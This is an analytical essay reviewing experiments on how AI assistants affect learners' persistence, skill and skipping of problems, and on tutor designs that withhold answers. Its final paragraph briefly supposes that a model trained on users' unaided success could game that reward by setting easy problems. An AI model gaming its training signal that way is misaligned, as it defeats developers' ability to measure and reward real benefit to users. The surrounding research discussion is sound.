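### How much of the gap comes from skipping

Liu and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of failure, but their published averages allow a rough calculation, because

share solved = share attempted × accuracy on attempted problems

In Experiment 1, the AI group attempted 80% of the test problems and solved 57%, so it got 0.57/0.80, or 71%, of its attempts right. The unaided group attempted 89% and solved 74%, an accuracy of 83%. The AI group therefore made 9 points fewer attempts. At the average accuracy of the two groups, 77%, those attempts would have produced about 7 points' worth of right answers. That is roughly two-fifths of the 17-point gap in solving, and lower accuracy accounts for the other 10 points. The same calculation for all three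 experiments gives:

| Experiment | Accuracy on attempts, AI group | Accuracy on attempts, unaided group | Gap in solving (points) | Share of gap from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fractions) | 71% | 83% | 17 | 41% |
| 2 (fractions) | 79% | 83% | 6 | 40% |
| 3 (reading) | 83% | 90% | 13 | 46% |

The shares are approximate because the published averages are rounded to whole percentages. The differences in Experiment 2 are so small that the true share there could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds.

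More seriously, the people who attempt a problem may differ between the groups. The calculation assumes that people who skipped would have done as well as those who tried. Skipping accounts for none of the gap if people in the AI group would have got every extra skipped problem wrong, and for about half of it in each experiment if they could have solved them all. When weak solvers do most of the skipping, the people left are better than average, so the accuracy figures also understate how much less able the AI group was.

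The flawed exclusions in Experiment 1 would lower the AI group's accuracy even if using the assistant had no effect. But accuracy was also lower in Experiment 2 among people who had solved all three pretest problems. Those who had used the assistant got 84% of their attempts right, compared with 89% for those who had worked alone. Skipping explains only about a quarter of the difference in solve rates between the two groups.

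Wrong answers and skipped problems can each come from either lost motivation or lost practice. A person who no longer cares to try may type a careless answer, and a person who is out of practice at dividing fractions may skip the problem. Researchers could test whether people were able to solve the problems they skipped by removing the skip button for a random half of each group and paying for right answers, so that people don't just type anything. If the gap between the groups in problems solved stays the same without the button, the skipped problems were mostly ones that people couldn't do.

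In Experiment 2, people who mainly asked the assistant for answers got 75% of their attempts right, and those who asked for hints got 80%. The 37 people who had an assistant but reported not using it got 96% right. The unaided group had also practised alone, but got only 83% right. The most likely reason is that people who were good at fractions saw no need for help. So some of the difference between people who asked for answers and everyone else probably existed before the practice began, even though their pretest scores were similar.

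### What the practice could have taught

Both fraction experiments repeated a practice problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, as the first problem in the test. Someone who had worked on it alone during practice had already found the answer, 11/20, or had seen the correct solution on the screen after a wrong answer.

The second test problem, (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4), also contains the same sum, as does one of the harder practice problems. A person who did all the practice alone had added 2/3 and 1/4 twice before the test, then needed the result in two of the three test problems. In Experiment 1 they had also worked out 3/4 − 1/2. Remembering these steps would raise accuracy and, by making the problems look easier, reduce skipping.

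This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because losing such practice is one real disadvantage of copying answers. But it means the test partly measures memory for particular sums. For this reason, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, which proposes a way to test what people retain after checking facts with AI, requires new items in the later test.

The reading experiment had no repeated texts, and five questions can't have made anyone a much better reader, though they could have taught people the format. In all the practice questions, and in the test, the right choice appears to be one in which the second writer doubts the first writer's argument. Anyone who noticed this could find the answer faster. Even so, lost practice is a weaker explanation here than in fractions. If reading ability hardly changed, the AI group's lower accuracy may also reflect less careful reading, and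 then much more than 46% of the gap could come from reduced effort.

### How the test conditions affect skipping

The test gave everyone reasons to skip. Participants earned a fixed $2.60 or $3.40 for a session of about 15 minutes, so each skip raised their hourly pay, and skipping carried no penalty. These conditions should raise the skip rate in both groups and can't by themselves create a difference between them. But they can make a difference easier to see, because people with little reason to continue may stop after a slight loss of ability or interest. The gap might be smaller in a test that paid for right answers, and we can infer little from Liu's results about how people behave when the outcome matters to them.

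The sudden removal of the assistant should raise skipping mainly in the AI group. In Experiments 2 and 3, the unaided group lost a sidebar that held only three solutions they had already seen, or a few general reading tips, so few people can have missed it much. The instructions warned only the AI group in Experiment 2, but both groups in Experiment 3, that their help would be unavailable for some problems.

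Annoyance at losing a useful tool would also raise the skip rate. It is a reaction to the removal rather than an effect of having had help, and it may pass in minutes. Researchers could isolate it by having another group do all but the last practice problem alone, giving them the assistant for that one, and then taking it away. This group would have practised nearly as much as the unaided group but lost the same tool as the AI group. If they skipped as often as the AI group, the removal would be the cause.

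The groups had also done different amounts of work before the test. Someone who has spent ten minutes working through fractions may be reluctant to give up on the last three, and probably already has a pen in hand and half a page of working. Someone who has been copying answers has put in little effort and may have to look for a pen. Both differences would raise skipping in the AI group relative to the unaided group. Tiredness would instead raise skipping in the unaided group, which had done more thinking. It is hard to say which effect is stronger in so short a session.

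Cheating could bias the skip rate in either direction. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside tools, but people often ignore such requests. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that in the first of four online pilot studies, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite stricter instructions. If people in Liu's unaided group secretly used a chatbot throughout, they would have skipped less and solved more, which would exaggerate the gap between the groups. If people in the AI group opened their own chatbot after losing access to the one provided, the measured gap would be too small.

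Most of these test conditions would widen the gap. Annoyance or a missing pen could plausibly cause a few extra skips, and the reading experiment's evidence on persistence consists of only about eighteen such skips. They are a less plausible explanation for lower accuracy among people who did try.

### Evidence that AI use displaces practice

After the second pilot, Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. They later ran their main experiment with 52 programmers, who each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, reports average scores of 50% for the group that had the assistant and 67% for the group without it.

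The recordings suggest why the two groups' quiz scores differed. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, while those with AI spent less time actively coding. The largest difference in scores was on debugging, or finding out why code fails, and the smallest was on reading code, which both groups had done. A general loss of motivation wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Both groups also said they enjoyed the tasks and found the quiz about equally difficult.

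As in Liu's second experiment, results varied with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and were the slowest. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, but this order would be expected if people learned by solving problems themselves.

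The programmers were learning something new, whereas most adults have studied fractions before. There is weaker evidence that established skills suffer too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study of colonoscopies in several hospitals, in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths when working without AI fell from 28.4% before their hospitals introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period. The paper also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues on a decision-making task, in which AI help improved performance and did not detectably harm later unaided work.

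*Faster Completion, Less Learning* looks for the same displacement in ordinary study. It uses 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, which employs four of the paper's five authors. The paper compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students. It did not detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

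The researchers then examined a separate set of college placement tests. In supervised tests, the odds of a right answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would lower a 60% chance of a right answer to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. It is hard to think of a cause other than AI that would lower scores in supervised tests and raise them in unsupervised ones. But the researchers did not observe anyone using AI, and the study times and test scores came from different students. The estimate for supervised tests is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 2% to 44%.

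In supervised placement tests, the time students spent on word problems did not fall relative to the time they spent on graph problems. The researchers take this as evidence that students had not lost motivation in general. It counts against the idea that getting quick answers at home makes people hurry everywhere, but their method would miss a loss of persistence that affected word and graph problems equally. The placement test also decides which courses a student can take, so even someone who had come to dislike effort would have a good reason to try. ALEKS records when a student answers "I don't know", which is close to a skip. Analyzing those answers on their own would reveal more about persistence than response times do.

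The logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* give the clearest sign of lost skill without lost persistence. Participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could ask an AI to reveal an object's position, which cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money, including in the final part.

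People with cheap help asked for it about twice as often as those with expensive help. In the final part, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, but the group that had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI and 87 for the group with expensive help. Because they kept working until they had done as well as the others, it is hard to argue that they had developed a dislike of effort, though the payment for right answers may have overcome such a dislike. The study did not measure skipping, and the evidence that cheap help reduced overall improvement was weak.

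Within the 20 minutes, the share of time people spent thinking before they asked for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. An extra minute of independent work was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. More determined people may both think longer and learn faster, so the extra minute may not have caused the improvement. If it did, whether people try first matters more than how often they ask for help.

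### How lost skill and reduced effort feed each other

Lost practice and reduced effort are rivals as explanations of a ten-minute experiment, but over months each could cause the other. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, use a mathematical model to work out when this happens. In its simplest version, skill, effort and AI help are interchangeable, and a person works until another unit of effort is no longer worth its cost:

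effort = worthwhile total − skill − AI help

Effort can't fall below zero. Suppose a total of 10 is worth reaching and a person's skill contributes 4. Working alone, they put in 6 units of effort. With AI help worth 3, they put in 3 units and still reach 10.

Over time, more effort makes people's skill more likely to rise, while forgetting lowers it at a constant rate. With AI help, this person makes less effort, so their skill tends to fall, say from 4 to 2. If skills fade quickly, the loss can eventually outweigh what the AI contributes, and a better assistant can leave people less productive. Aouad and colleagues expect this with recently learned, advanced skills, such as using a new code library, but not with basic ones that people rarely forget. Their model therefore gives more reason to worry about Shen and Tamkin's programmers than about adults adding fractions.

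In the simple version, lower skill makes people work harder, which slows the decline in skill, so there is no vicious circle. A person whose skill has fallen to 2 puts in 5 units of effort with the assistant, up from 3 before the decline, and would put in 8 without it. On this account, AI users who lose their assistant should try harder than people who worked alone, which is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found.

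Low effort and declining skill reinforce each other when Aouad and colleagues add to their model the assumptions that the AI sometimes fails and that skilled people are better at noticing when it does. For example, the AI might fail one time in five, and effort might be worthwhile only if the chance that it will be needed is above one-half. Someone who can't tell good output from bad sees a one-in-five chance every time, so they never make the effort, and their skill declines. An expert who recognizes the failures works on those tasks and stays skilled. Under some conditions, the population splits into skilled and unskilled groups, with few people in between. This result is theoretical, and Aouad and colleagues did not fit the model to data on real users.

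It can't explain Liu's results, because that assistant had the correct solution to every problem and participants had little to check. But the model also assumes that every bit of effort improves the output, whereas half a solution to a fraction problem gets no credit. Problems like this can create a vicious circle even when the AI never fails. With the values used earlier for the inequality, a person tries a problem only if their chance of solving it is above 0.6. Suppose copying answers has lowered a student's chance from 0.65 to 0.55. She now skips problems she would have tried, gets no practice from them, and her chance falls further. Easier problems would get her practicing again, because her chance of solving them is still high enough to make trying worthwhile.

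## What the mechanisms predict for the design of AI assistants

Easier problems can get a discouraged student practising again. The designer of an AI assistant can also change when it helps and how much of a solution it reveals. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) explains that education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the *assistance dilemma*. Each explanation for the loss of persistence suggests a different way to resolve this dilemma.

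### What each explanation recommends

Learned industriousness requires that reward follow effort, so the assistant should wait for a real attempt and then credit the work in it. For example, it could tell a student that she found the right common denominator and made a mistake only in the last step. It shouldn't praise a copied answer.

Under the narrow version of learned helplessness, people come to expect that thinking makes no difference, so an assistant should build on the user's own reasoning. If a student starts adding 2/3 and 1/4 in twenty-fourths, the assistant should continue in twenty-fourths, even though twelfths would be neater.

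Research on extinction supports giving help intermittently, because people who sometimes fail and later succeed learn to keep going. Contrast effects are a reason to reduce help gradually and announce when it will end, so that the drop is neither large nor sudden. If AI help has changed people's sense of how long work should take, the assistant should also avoid finishing in seconds what takes the user a minute.

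To support self-efficacy, the assistant could record what people did alone and show it to them before help ends, for example, "You solved eight of these without a hint."

If lost practice is the cause, hints should leave the key step to the user. For 3/4 ÷ 1/2, the assistant might ask how many halves fit into three quarters. Li and colleagues describe an older distinction between *instrumental* help-seeking, in which learners ask for just enough help to continue, and *executive* help-seeking, in which they ask someone else to do the step. Executive help-seeking is associated with poorer learning afterwards. Li and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain their reasoning moderately improved learning, so a question may sometimes work better than a hint.

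Effort discounting also predicts that users will tend to take whatever is easiest. In the invented units used earlier, asking a chatbot for an answer was worth 0.9 and working alone 0.3. An obstacle such as a delay would have to lower the value of asking by more than 0.6 to change that choice, which is more than the 0.5 subtracted for the effort of solving the problem. If a good hint raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.95 and cuts the effort from 0.5 to 0.3, working with the hint is worth 0.65, and the obstacle only has to lower the value of asking by just over 0.25. Better hints may therefore do more than longer delays to get users to work on problems themselves.

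Obstacles should also work better on people who want to solve the problem themselves. If someone values a copied answer at only 0.5, asking is worth 0.425 to them, and an obstacle of 0.13 makes working alone more attractive than asking, even without a hint.

### Where the recommendations conflict

Gradual fading usually begins with a lot of help. Learned industriousness and lost practice both predict that this is a bad start, because the first successes come without effort and the first problems teach little. *The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) recommends beginning a new idea with a hard attempt without AI, then allowing hints and examples, and ending with an unaided test. A designer could follow this advice and still use fading by gradually reducing hints and never offering complete answers.

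Advance notice also works against intermittent help. If the assistant tells people exactly which problems they will have to solve without help, it spares them the frustration that, in Amsel's theory, teaches them to persist.

An accurate record of solo work can discourage people. By the rule of succession used earlier, someone who solved 5 of 12 problems alone would estimate a 43% chance of solving the next one, lower than the 50% estimated by someone who copied all twelve answers. Praise for effort won't change that estimate much. It would be better for the assistant to offer easier problems, so that the person can improve their record.

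### A fraction tutor under three policies

Suppose an adult who is relearning fractions does 12 practice problems with a tutor and then 20 problems alone. The tutor follows one of three policies:

- **Answers on request.** It gives the complete answer whenever the person asks.
- **Attempt first.** It responds only after the person enters a line of working, then gives one hint at a time and leaves the key step to them.
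- **Fading.** It gives answers on request for problems 1 to 4, then only for problems 6 and 8, and announces this schedule at the start.

We assume the person copies whenever they can, copying takes 10 seconds and working takes 60, and their own first attempt is right two times in three. The reference point starts at 60 seconds and moves by the formula given earlier.

| Explanation | Answers on request | Attempt first | Fading |
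|---|---|---|---|
| Learned industriousness | Most skipping, since success never follows effort | Least skipping | In between, since half the answers are copied |
| Learned helplessness | Most skipping, if the person sees that thinking changed nothing | Little skipping | Little skipping, since the last four answers depend on thinking |
| Intermittent reward | Most skipping, since there were no failures to learn from | Less skipping, though a hint followed every failure | Least skipping, since some failures brought no help |
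| Contrast | Most skipping, since work suddenly takes six times as long | Little skipping | Little on the test, but some during practice |
| Shifted reference point | First problem feels 49 seconds too long | First problem feels normal | First problem feels 8 seconds too long |
| Self-efficacy | Expects to solve 50% | Expects to solve 64% | Expects to solve 63% |
| Lost practice | Most skipping, after working on no problems | Least skipping, after working on 12 | In between, after working on 6 |

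The first policy leaves the person below the 60% threshold used earlier, so if self-efficacy were the only factor, they would skip after that policy and keep trying after the other two.

Every explanation predicts that people will skip most often after using an assistant that gives answers on request. An experiment that only compared an open chatbot with a guarded one could therefore show that design affects skipping without showing which explanation is right. Comparing fading help with help that requires an attempt first would be more informative, because intermittent reward predicts less skipping after fading, while learned industriousness and lost practice predict less after a required attempt. Researchers could then use a test of transfer to distinguish learned industriousness from lost practice.

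Effort discounting isn't in the table because it matters mainly during practice. Under the attempt-first policy, a person can type a line of nonsense to get a hint, or paste the problem into another chatbot. Anyone who pastes every problem into another chatbot has in effect chosen the first policy.

The experiment would need about 1,570 people per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.10, the difference in skipping in Liu's second experiment. Detecting a d of 0.20 would take about 390 per policy.

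### An open chatbot and a guarded tutor

In the high-school experiment reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), students with unrestricted GPT-4 did better in practice and worse on the exam. Other classes had a guarded tutor that ran on the same model. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes how the two tools differed. The open chatbot received each problem and an instruction to act as a tutor. The guarded tutor also received correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints but not answers.

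About fifty classes at a school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

Students who had practised without AI averaged 32% on the exam. Those who had practised with the open chatbot scored about 5 percentage points lower (the 17% relative loss reported earlier, d about 0.19), and those who had used the guarded tutor scored 0.4 points lower (95% confidence interval from about 3 points lower to 2 points higher). The guarded tutor avoided most of the harm but brought no clear benefit on the exam, although it had more than doubled scores during practice.

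Lost practice explains these results best. Students' most common message to the open chatbot was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it that question ten times for each problem, it was right only 51% of the time. But when the chatbot tended to use faulty logic on a practice problem, the harm on the matching exam problem was not clearly greater, so misleading answers were probably not the main cause. Self-doubt explains the results less well, because students with the open chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others.

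The experiment can't separate the effect of hints from the effect of accuracy, since only the guarded tutor had the correct solutions. It is also weak evidence about persistence, because the researchers measured exam scores and students had grades to work for. In Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, points out that they tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. A better tool may improve learning. Brcic and Frljic cite an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which undergraduates learned more than twice as much physics from a carefully engineered AI tutor as from an active-learning class.

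### The button that revealed the best move

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025), the training study mentioned earlier, used chess. According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), the 216 participants were all chess club members with at least a year of training. They could earn bonuses of up to $150.

In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, players played training games against a computer for 12 weeks. The platform alerted all players when a position offered an important opportunity, without revealing the move. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed. Some players, chosen at random, could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

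Players who had a button for AI help improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those without it, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. They pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said the button made training feel less rewarding.

The drop in games is the closest measure of persistence in these tests of design, but it is a rough one. Playing less often over 12 weeks differs from giving up on a hard position, and the players still had the button. The drop also doesn't account for the whole learning loss. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%. The actual gain was 30%, so players must also have learned less from each game.

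Using the button harmed learning most on positions that were hard but within the player's ability, and made little difference on trivial or hopelessly difficult ones. Lost practice predicts this pattern, since players had something to gain only from working on positions they could just manage. The lost sense of accomplishment suggests that V, the value of success, fell as well.

The rise in requests could reflect a growing dislike of effort or a shifting reference point. It could also result from how the platform matched the computer's strength to each player's level. If the platform counted assisted games when judging that level, players who used the button often would have faced stronger opponents and needed more help.

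INSEAD Knowledge concludes that designers should resist giving learners unlimited control over help. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the two groups differed both in who controlled the help and in whether it gave away moves in advance, which the button did and the automatic alerts never did. Testing a button that only produced alerts would show whether control by itself does harm. On-demand help was not necessarily worse than no platform. Glessmer reports that both groups learned more than players outside the study, though that comparison wasn't randomized.

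### Letting a program decide when to allow AI

In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) tested whether the timing of students' access to an ordinary chatbot matters. They trained a program on simulated students using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn more points. The program earned points when a student finished a task and when it allowed AI after a struggle, and it lost points when it allowed AI too early.

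In the experiment, 105 university students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered questions on each. Some could always use a chatbot, some never could, and the rest could use it only when the program allowed it. After a group drawing activity to clear their short-term memory, everyone took a test alone.

| Access to the chatbot | Test score (out of 8) | Average number of requests | Answers judged correctly as right or wrong (out of 8) |
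|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 4.03 | 11.3 | 5.17 |
| Timed by the program | 5.11 | 2.5 | 5.95 |
| Never | 5.25 | 0 | 5.84 |

Timed access was better than constant access (d = 0.59) but no better than no access. The simplest explanation is that the timed group did well because it barely used the chatbot; 43% of its members never used it. To find out whether the program chose good moments, the researchers would need a yoked control, in which each student gets access at the times the program chose for another student.

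The difference between timed and constant access is also less certain than it looks. Everyone in a workshop session had the same kind of access, and there were only nine sessions, so a distracting room could have lowered the scores of a whole group. Rotter and colleagues analysed the results as if they had assigned access to each student separately.

The last column of the table gives some support to the idea that working alone improves self-knowledge, but students who never had AI still overestimated their scores by 1.3 points on average, as much as those who always had it.

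One student with timed access noticed that wrong answers unlocked the AI and felt tempted to give them on purpose. This is a predictable fault in any assistant that unlocks after failed attempts, because it reinforces failing. An assistant that follows Eisenberger's theory would have to detect effort itself, for instance by checking whether a wrong answer contains relevant working.

Rotter and colleagues didn't measure giving up. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that encourages people to ask AI for more targeted help. Participants did rate how well they managed their effort, and their ratings rose by an average of 0.2 points with both the tool and the comparison version. Knowledge scores rose by 1.9 points with the tool and 1.2 with the comparison version, a difference that could be due to chance.

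### ChatGPT's study mode

OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. *Introducing study mode* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how ChatGPT in this mode asks guiding questions, gives hints and sets quizzes instead of giving the answer outright. The mode works through written instructions to the model, much like the guarded tutor in Turkey. OpenAI plans to train the same behaviour into its main models later.

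Users can turn study mode off in the middle of a conversation. Effort discounting predicts that many will do so when a problem gets hard, because they can then get the complete answer with little effort. They may not need to turn it off, since OpenAI acknowledges on a help page that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer.

A college writing teacher found something similar in Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026). Study mode handled a deliberate mistake in scientific notation well, explaining the correction step by step. With an essay, it said it would not write the paper, then suggested a thesis with blanks to fill in, and later rewrote the opening paragraph as an "example". This was one teacher's trial, but it suggests that hints are easier to keep separate from answers in arithmetic than in writing, where a student can submit a good example as finished work.

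OpenAI tested study mode in a randomized study of more than 300 college students preparing for two exams, and *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into some students' study time. The study can't show whether questions and hints work better than direct answers, because no group had ordinary ChatGPT, and the exams didn't measure persistence.

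OpenAI intends to track what it calls task persistence, or how far learners push through difficult material. Its measurement system is being tested with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. Part of the system rates persistence from students' conversations with ChatGPT. A student can persist with a patient tutor and still give up quickly when working alone, so the trial will be relevant to Liu's findings only if the researchers also observe students working without AI.

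### Objections to withholding help

An adult who asks a question and gets a hint may feel that the assistant is treating them like a child. Restrictions can also provoke resistance. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), an article on AI in education, predicts that students will resist tutors that try to prevent them from using other tools. People are also entitled to decide which skills they want, and a 6-point difference on a fractions test does not justify a company overriding a clear request.

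Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, show with a mathematical model that AI can leave people worse off even if they never use it, when it is tempting and resisting it takes effort. The usual economic defence of free choice, that an extra option can't hurt because people can ignore it, fails in this case. In the units used earlier, if resisting the chatbot reduces the value of working alone by 0.2, that value falls from 0.3 to 0.1, which is no better than skipping. But under some conditions in the model, AI leads people to acquire more skill, so the model doesn't favour restriction in every case.

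Some learners would welcome a limit. Poulidis and colleagues asked players who had used the button what they would choose for future training, and 40% picked no tips at all, the most popular option. A designer could offer such people a lock that they set before starting and can't remove until the session ends. This avoids most of the paternalism, because users impose the limit on themselves. It wouldn't help people who don't see a problem, and the fact that 60% chose something else is a reason not to make it compulsory.

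Friction can also burden the people it helps. *Why it is Worth Making An Effort when Learning With GenAI* (Rogers, 2025) describes a study in which 20 people made simulated investments with two AI assistants. One recommended trades. The other asked people to write down their own reasoning first and then commented on it, which is close to the design that follows from the helplessness account. Participants found the writing burdensome but valued the effort, and the second assistant led to better decisions. They also liked the first assistant because it suggested ideas they wouldn't have had themselves.

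Many tasks involve no skill that the user wants to keep. Someone who needs a fraction converted to scale a recipe has no reason to practise, and a hint would only slow them down. Brcic and Frljic argue that even in education, only effort on the skill being learned is worth protecting. A student who is learning to interpret data gains little from formatting the table by hand. André's view that people avoid wasted effort leads to the same advice. An assistant that makes users do unnecessary work may even teach them that effort is pointless.

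The assistant therefore has to find out whether the user wants to learn, and often it can only do so by asking. A question at the start of a session takes a few seconds. Guessing from the content is less reliable, since a fraction problem could come from a pupil, a parent checking homework or a cook.

The most practical objection is that users can switch to another assistant. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another member of staff made sure that students used only the program they had been given, but a student at home has no such supervision. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* points out that limiting AI in school also most disadvantages students who have no access to it elsewhere. Software cannot reliably catch students who do use AI elsewhere, because a determined student can retype a chatbot's reasoning at a believable pace. The article concludes that the real task is to get learners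 to choose effort, for instance by giving them assignments that interest them and marking how they worked as well as the result.

This weakens the case for strict limits more than the case for good defaults. The chess players had to press a button for help with each move, and their use of it grew over weeks, so people may come to rely on AI without ever deciding to. A small obstacle could slow this, such as the 30-second wait before a hint or the cap on requests per session that Knowledge at Wharton suggests. The earlier calculation implies that such measures will mostly help people who already want to do the work. The chess results also suggest this, since the more motivated players lost less from having the button.

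### Changing what models are trained to do

Liu and colleagues describe user-facing measures, including assistants that ask questions instead of answering, as "band-aids" that might help a little but would not remove the temptation to hand over work. In their view, developers train assistants to satisfy users in the moment, and should broaden that objective to include what people can do without AI.

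The guarded tutor is good evidence against the first half of this argument. It ran on the same model as the open chatbot, and changing its instructions and giving it the solutions was enough to avoid most of the harm to learning. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an assistant that asks questions could preserve persistence, and they see the results for people who asked for hints as a reason to find out. But the guarded tutor worked in a supervised classroom, and Liu and colleagues' point about temptation still applies where users can switch the tutor off.

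Retraining wouldn't remove the temptation either, because if one company's model starts to hold back answers, impatient users can switch to a competitor's. The only advantage of retraining over a separate study mode is that it reaches people who would never turn such a mode on. For the same reason, it would annoy more people who just want an answer, unless the model can tell which users those are.

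Developers would also need a signal to train on. Users' approval is available immediately, but the effect on their abilities appears later, when they work alone and the developer usually can't see them. Rotter's program got around this by learning from simulated students, earning points when it allowed AI use after a student had struggled. But the points were based on the researchers' theory of good teaching, not on any observed gain in what people could do alone.

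A more direct method would be to occasionally ask consenting users to try a problem without help, and to reward the model when they solve it or keep trying. Someone other than the model would have to set the problems, because the model could otherwise raise its score by setting easy ones. Developers would also have to count skipped problems separately from wrong answers, because a model trained only to improve test scores might teach people more about fractions without making them more willing to attempt a hard problem.
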